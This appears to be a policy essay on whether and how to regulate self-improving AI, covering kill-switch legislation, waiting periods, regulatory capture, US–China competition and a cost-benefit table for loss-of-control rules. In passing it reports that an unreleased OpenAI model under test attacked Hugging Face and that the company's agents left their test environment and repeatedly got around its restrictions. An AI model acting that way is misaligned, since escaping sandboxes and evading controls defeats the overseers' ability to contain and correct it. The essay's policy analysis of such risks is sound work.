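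Ted Lieu, the fourth-ranking House Democrat, hopes to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face came from a test of an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have covered it. A laboratory could also use one unreleased model to build another without coming under the bill.

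Even the majority party has not settled who would write a stricter law. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some future committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own authority. States could act sooner. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, could require a waiting period unless a federal law prevented it.

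## Whether these systems need rules of their own

Self-improving AI can differ from ordinary software without needing a separate law. Surgeons and plumbers do very different work, yet courts judge both by whether they took reasonable care. Anyone who wants special rules for self-improving AI has to explain why general law, or the existing rules for products that change after approval, would work worse.

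### The law of the horse

In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), the American federal judge Frank Easterbrook made a well-known argument against writing special law for new technology. He recalled a law school dean who was proud that his university offered no course on "the law of the horse". Many court cases deal with horse sales, horse racing or people kicked by horses, but a student who read only those cases would learn contract law and negligence badly. Easterbrook advised lawyers to work out sound general law on intellectual property and then apply it to computer networks.

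He also doubted that lawyers knew enough to do anything more ambitious. He thought their predictions about technology were usually wrong, and his own knowledge of the internet would be out of date in five years, if not five months. Courts had not even settled when a researcher may photocopy an article.

His advice favours technology-neutral regulation, which sets out what people must achieve or avoid without naming the technology they use. A law against breaking into computers, for example, applies whether the intruder uses a fixed program or an agent that rewrites itself. Legislators don't have to amend such a law whenever the technology changes, and they don't have to agree on a definition of self-improvement, which would be hard. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) notes that some people use the term for any feedback from a model's capabilities to its further improvement,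 while others reserve it for strong feedback. A law that adopted the broader meaning could cover every company whose engineers use an AI coding assistant.

In *The Law of the Horse* (1999), the law professor Lawrence Lessig replied to Easterbrook that lawyers could learn something general about regulation by working through the particular problems of the internet. The same is true of self-improving AI. Rules that take effect at sale worked well enough while unreleased software did little harm, but they leave a gap when a laboratory uses one unreleased model to build the next.

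A neutral rule that made every company assess the risks of every program it used internally could close that gap, but it would be very burdensome because it would cover millions of spreadsheets. To avoid this, legislators would have to limit the duty to some technology, such as frontier models, or to activities that could cause very large harm. The second option stays neutral and would also cover a laboratory that works with dangerous viruses, but officials would still need to work out what the duty meant for a company that trains AI.

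Easterbrook thought that because legislators often make mistakes, they should start with rules that are easy to reverse. He had in mind reversal through private bargains, as when authors waive a legal right they don't need. The billions of people who might suffer from a failed AI experiment can't bargain with the laboratory, so legislators would have to reverse a mistaken rule themselves. His principle then favours whichever rule legislators could most easily undo, which is not always the rule that leaves companies alone.

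### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made a broader case against special treatment in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. A better model affects people only after companies build products with it and customers change how they work, which can be slow. Better software let self-driving cars drive in more places, and the data from those drives improved the software further, but the process took more than two decades because each expansion had to be safe.

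On this view, benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, so regulators should concentrate on deployment even if a system can improve itself. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a model that doubled its skill at chemistry would still need someone to sell it chemicals.

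Their preferred policy is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. The journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers may justify extraordinary government measures, praised their economic argument but asked what would follow if the "normal" view was wrong. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their May 2026 reply published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls a measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

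Limiting the spread of a dangerous technology can take great effort. For nuclear weapons it has taken an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though bomb-makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan say that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and that rivals can match a leading model within months. They would prefer paying people to report software flaws, helping hospitals and power companies test their defences, and screening orders for synthetic DNA, all of which help wherever an attack comes from. They accept that the American government is bad at this kind of patient work, which is one reason that orders to AI companies look attractive.

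Their objections are strongest against attempts to keep dangerous abilities away from the public. A waiting period passed by Congress would restrict companies before anyone had demonstrated the harm, but it looks much less extraordinary by their own test because it would burden the companies that create the risk and go through normal lawmaking.

Resilience also has limits as a defence against AI that builds AI. It would help against an agent that escapes and attacks a hospital, just as it helps against a human hacker. But defenders need time to repair weaknesses between attacks, and rapid self-improvement could shorten that time. Serious harm can also begin before a company deploys anything in the usual sense, since the attack on Hugging Face came from a test inside OpenAI.

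Narayanan later accepted a narrow exception for full recursive self-improvement (RSI). O'Reilly reports that Narayanan had earlier expected adoption to stay slow even after RSI arrived. In September 2026, Narayanan still predicted no sudden jump, even if AI took over every task that people can specify, because people would still do the hard-to-specify work between those tasks. He thinks this human bottleneck keeps people in control. Full RSI would remove the bottleneck, and he called that closed loop a more important and tractable target for regulation than computing thresholds. He welcomed OpenAI's statement that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely".

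This is consistent with his emphasis on deployment if using a model to build its successor counts as deploying it. It also fits a Jotwell review of the original essay. The reviewer writes that Narayanan and Kapoor object only to overly aggressive safety laws, such as a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and not to laws against the harms AI already causes.

Dean Ball reached a similar position from a different starting point. In Hyperdimensional, he supports laws that keep people in control of AI development, along with embedded evaluators, audits and disclosure of incidents. But he fears that worry about full RSI will turn into hostility towards any use of AI to improve AI. He thinks parts of the climate movement made a similar shift, from opposing carbon emissions to opposing energy use in general. AI that designs dangerous chemicals can also design useful materials,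 and companies rely on AI to monitor their agents and do safety research.

Ball works for OpenAI, which a broad ban would hurt, but his point about safety research is still a good objection to such a ban. It is a weaker objection to a waiting period that exempts safety work.

### What a regulator would have to know

A regulator knows less about how a frontier laboratory's models work than the laboratory does, which matters more for some rules than for others. An official who had to approve each training method would need to understand it about as well as the researchers do. An official enforcing a waiting period would mainly need to know when training ended and which model each research agent used. A narrow rule about self-improvement can therefore take less expertise to enforce than a general duty to make AI safe.

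David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, thinks requiring approval for AI models would slow everyone down. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling one proposed testing body a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He says the agencies that approve drugs and aircraft take years, and China would win while American models awaited approval.

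Staffing largely determines whether a queue forms. Suppose six companies each finish six frontier models a year, and each model takes a team of testers 60 days. Six teams could keep up with the 36 models. Three teams could test only about 18, so after a year another 18 would be waiting, and the last would wait about a year more. A legislature that creates an approval power without paying for testers would prove Sacks right. A fixed waiting period is less likely to cause a queue, because it can end without anyone making a decision.

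Sacks also expects "pure regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator would end up serving the companies it regulates. Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff that new ones can't, and a regulator that needs technical experts may have to hire them from the laboratories. Legislators could reduce this risk, but not remove it, by paying officials well, restricting moves between the agency and the companies, and having the agency rather than the company choose evaluators.

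Officials could also misuse the power to stop a model. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Dario Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. A government could realistically threaten to block a company's model because the company had criticised it or refused a military contract. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk as a troubling example of state control over AI.

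This is a good reason to prefer narrow powers. The law could list the grounds for stopping a model, require written reasons, and let a court review the order within days. A regulator that may only check that a company waited 60 days has little opportunity to punish its critics, and much less than one that may lengthen the wait "substantially", as Amodei proposes.

### Whether the proposals favour Anthropic

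Critics across the political spectrum suspect Anthropic's motives. Hot Air, a conservative opinion site, argues that Amodei wants rules his company can meet and its competitors can't, and outside evaluators who share its founders' connections and beliefs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants more regulation, but not by the industry. He points out that Anthropic is ahead in the race it proposes to slow, and that it was preparing to sell shares while describing a potential market of $30 trillion.

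Some details support the suspicion. Hot Air quotes an allegation that Anthropic circulated draft legislation defining frontier models as those trained with 10^25 operations, about 1% of what today's largest models use. If the allegation is true, the draft could cover companies far behind the frontier, although Amodei says the rules he supports apply "entirely or disproportionately" to frontier companies. Parekh reports in *AI* (2026) that Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei published his proposals. Investors evidently did not expect the plan to ruin the company, but perhaps only because they doubted that Congress would pass it.

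Anthropic can answer that the rules would bind it too, and that its caution has already set it back. Amodei says the company probably gave up a large part of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos models. He also opposes broad federal preemption of state AI laws, which a company seeking light regulation might be expected to support. However, his lobbyists backed a draft that would have overridden some of those laws. In his September essay, he acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation draws accusations of regulatory capture.

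METR told readers that Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence from the published report, which is some evidence against the charge that evaluators are Anthropic's friends. Shared beliefs might still affect which risks evaluators look for, so it would be sensible to include some evaluators who don't share them.

Future decisions will say more about the company's motives than its essays do:

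| Decision | Would suggest commercial advantage | Would suggest concern about safety |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies the law covers | Anthropic wants a low threshold that also burdens smaller rivals | It accepts a threshold that rises with the frontier |
| Who chooses the evaluators | Anthropic wants to choose its own | It accepts evaluators whom a regulator assigns |
| Anthropic trains the best model | It asks for exceptions to the wait | It waits in full |
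| A bill would let officials block its models | Its lobbyists try to weaken the bill | Its lobbyists support the bill |

People may support a rule out of both principle and self-interest, and their motives don't settle whether the rule is good. In the United States, Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for religious reasons, and bootleggers liked the laws because they increased bootleggers' profits. Whether such a law was wise depended on how it affected drinking and crime. Similarly, Congress can adopt a waiting period because it reduces risk and reject a threshold that mainly burdens small companies.

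### If China does not wait

A law passed by Congress would bind laboratories in the United States but not those in China. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. In the worked example, a 60-day waiting period delayed the fifth model by about 100 days. If Chinese laboratories did not slow down, that delay would shrink a six-month lead to about 80 days and a twelve-month lead to a little under nine months.

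The lead may already be smaller. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and it scored 0.6 points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun to release two months earlier, on one index. If the lead were really two months, the delay in the example would more than erase it. But a single index is weak evidence, and the example assumes that each model doubles the speed of research. If Chinese laboratories learn partly from American models, slower American progress would slow them too.

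Every month of lost lead matters to people who mainly fear a Chinese military advantage, but keeping the lead does little to reassure people who mainly fear that AI will escape human control, whoever builds it. Amodei fears both, so he wants to slow frontier AI development in the United States while keeping restrictions on advanced chip exports to China. The restrictions protect the American lead, but combining them with a slowdown gives Beijing a reason to see the slowdown as part of a plan against China.

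Neither the US nor the Chinese government has said it would accept a binding limit on self-improvement. Donald Trump dismissed the call to slow down by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". After Amodei's September essay, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", Hot Air reports. Yet China's AI Safety Governance Framework warns of a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement. Trump and Xi Jinping have agreed to begin a dialogue on AI risks, and Amodei has praised their plan for a hotline to report incidents.

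Ro Khanna hopes to turn those talks into a treaty that bans RSI and lets inspectors monitor the leading laboratories. According to IANS, he told NBC that Beijing doesn't want to lose control of AI either, and has more to fear because it is a more closed society. He is probably right that Beijing is afraid of this, but it may trust its own laboratories to keep control and be more afraid of losing the race. Two days before Amodei's essay, 33 researchers from ByteDance and several Chinese research institutions posted a five-stage road map to genuine RSI. Chinese officials may not share their aims, but a treaty would have to stop work that skilled researchers in China want to do.

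The United States could take some useful measures without waiting for China. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) treats resilience and risk management as core parts of a competitive national strategy. Better protection of model weights, for example, makes it harder for a rival to catch up by stealing them. A waiting period, however, would give up some speed. Congress could shorten it if a foreign laboratory came close to catching up, but companies would then have a reason to exaggerate how close the laboratory was.

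### Mistakes in both directions

If legislators act too early and pass a needless rule, people lose benefits until someone repeals it. But if they act too late and people permanently lose control of an AI system, no later law can correct the mistake.

A simple calculation shows when this asymmetry justifies a rule. Let *p* be the probability that people permanently lose control without the rule, *f* the share of that risk the rule removes, *L* the loss, and *C* the cost of the rule. The rule is worth having when *p × f × L* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C ÷ (f × L)*.

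Suppose *L* is $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world produces in a year. This is a low figure for a disaster that might kill everyone. Suppose also that the rule costs $100 billion a year in delayed medicines, products and research. The table shows how likely loss of control would have to be to justify the rule.

| When legislators repeal the rule | Rule removes 50% of the risk | 20% of the risk | 5% of the risk |
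|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2% |
| After 3 years | 0.6% | 1.5% | 6% |
| After 10 years | 2% | 5% | 20% |

A legislator who puts the probability *p* at 1 in 10,000 should reject every rule in the table, while one who puts it at 10% should accept all but a weak rule that lasts ten years. Much of the disagreement about premise 5 is therefore about *p*, although people often argue about it in terms of freedom or bureaucracy.

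Nobody knows *p*. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That makes a runaway process less likely. He adds that he could be wrong, and people could also lose control of an AI that improves steadily. Jonathan Zittrain says in the Harvard Gazette that anyone with a firm timetable for recursive self-improvement strikes him as "deluded or selling something".

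Narayanan and Kapoor think such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises their argument that insurers can price a risk because they have records of past claims, while nobody has comparable records for an AI catastrophe. This is a fair criticism of anyone who quotes *p* to the nearest percentage point. But legislators still have to decide, and those who reject a rule act as though *p* were below the threshold, whether or not they name a figure.

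If *L* is large enough, the calculation would also justify almost any rule against even an extremely unlikely disaster, so legislators should ask for evidence that the danger could really arise. There is some evidence for loss of control, because OpenAI's agents left their test environment and kept finding ways around the company's restrictions. But people regained control, so the incident shows that a company can lose control temporarily and is much weaker evidence that everyone could lose it permanently.

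Early mistakes in regulation are also not always reversible. If a rule delays a drug, repealing the rule later does not help the patients who died waiting. Agencies and the companies that profit from a rule may fight its repeal, and a country that loses its lead because of a rule may not regain it. A rule could also raise the risk if it shifted development to a less careful laboratory. In that case *f* would be negative, and no value of *p* would justify the rule.

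Legislators can choose measures they would have little reason to regret if the fear proves exaggerated. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, call these low-regret policies. They want the government to prepare the option of slowing automated AI research before anyone knows whether it will be needed. *Radical Optionality* argues on similar grounds that governments should build their capacity to oversee AI. It assumes that AI could transform society within ten years and that such a powerful technology with military uses will need some oversight in any case.

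Measuring how much research AI does, training inspectors and requiring companies to keep records would all fit this approach. Rules that do slow companies down could expire after two years unless Congress renewed them. That would limit the harm from acting too early, but the rules could lapse just when people needed them.

### Three answers to the five cases

Legislators can rely on ordinary law, extend the existing rules for products that change, or write rules specific to RSI. The table applies each option to the five cases, from the trading program to the loop with no person in it.

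| Case | Ordinary law | Existing rules for changing products | Rules specific to RSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading program | Compensates some losses, but too slowly to prevent a crash | Automatic limits on orders already work fairly well | Would not apply |
| Nightly spam filter | Enough | Would cost more than the harm they prevent | Should not apply, but a broad definition might |
| Agent that rewrites its tools | Covers injuries, but often not financial losses | A good fit: fixed limits on access and tests for each change | Unnecessary unless the agent gets much better at improving itself |
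| Laboratory with approved training runs | Acts after the harm, which may exceed the company's assets | A poor fit: nobody can list the changes in advance | Evaluators, records and perhaps a waiting period |
| Loop with no person | May come too late | No fixed product and no human decision to check | A ban, or approval before the loop starts |

The trading program and the spam filter do not justify separate rules for recursive self-improvement. Ordinary law may not be enough for the agent, but its maker could follow something like the FDA's change plans, with limits that the agent cannot edit. A regulator would not need to decide whether the agent's improvement was recursive.

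The clearest case for a special rule is a self-improvement loop with no person in it. Ball, Narayanan, Amodei and OpenAI disagree about many things, but all accept that companies should not hand control of AI development to AI, at least until someone can show that it is safe. A ban would have few drawbacks now because no company is known to run such a loop. The drawbacks would be much greater if the loop became possible and safe, so the law should specify what evidence would lift the ban.

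The three answers conflict mainly over the laboratory. Many critics who accept a ban on the loop oppose slowing the laboratory's work, because it also produces better medicines, stronger security and safety research.

The two cases are hard to separate in practice. A laboratory could gradually become the loop as its staff let AI choose more of the experiments and check more of the results. To enforce a ban on the loop, an inspector would have to find out whether people or AI make those decisions, so even the narrow rule requires some access to the laboratory. Ball's support for embedded evaluators suggests that this access need not be controversial. Whether the laboratory should also have to wait is a harder question. A legislator who puts the chance of losing control at 1 in 10,000 could send in inspectors and let the work continue at full speed, while one who puts it at 5% would have reason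 to require the wait as well.
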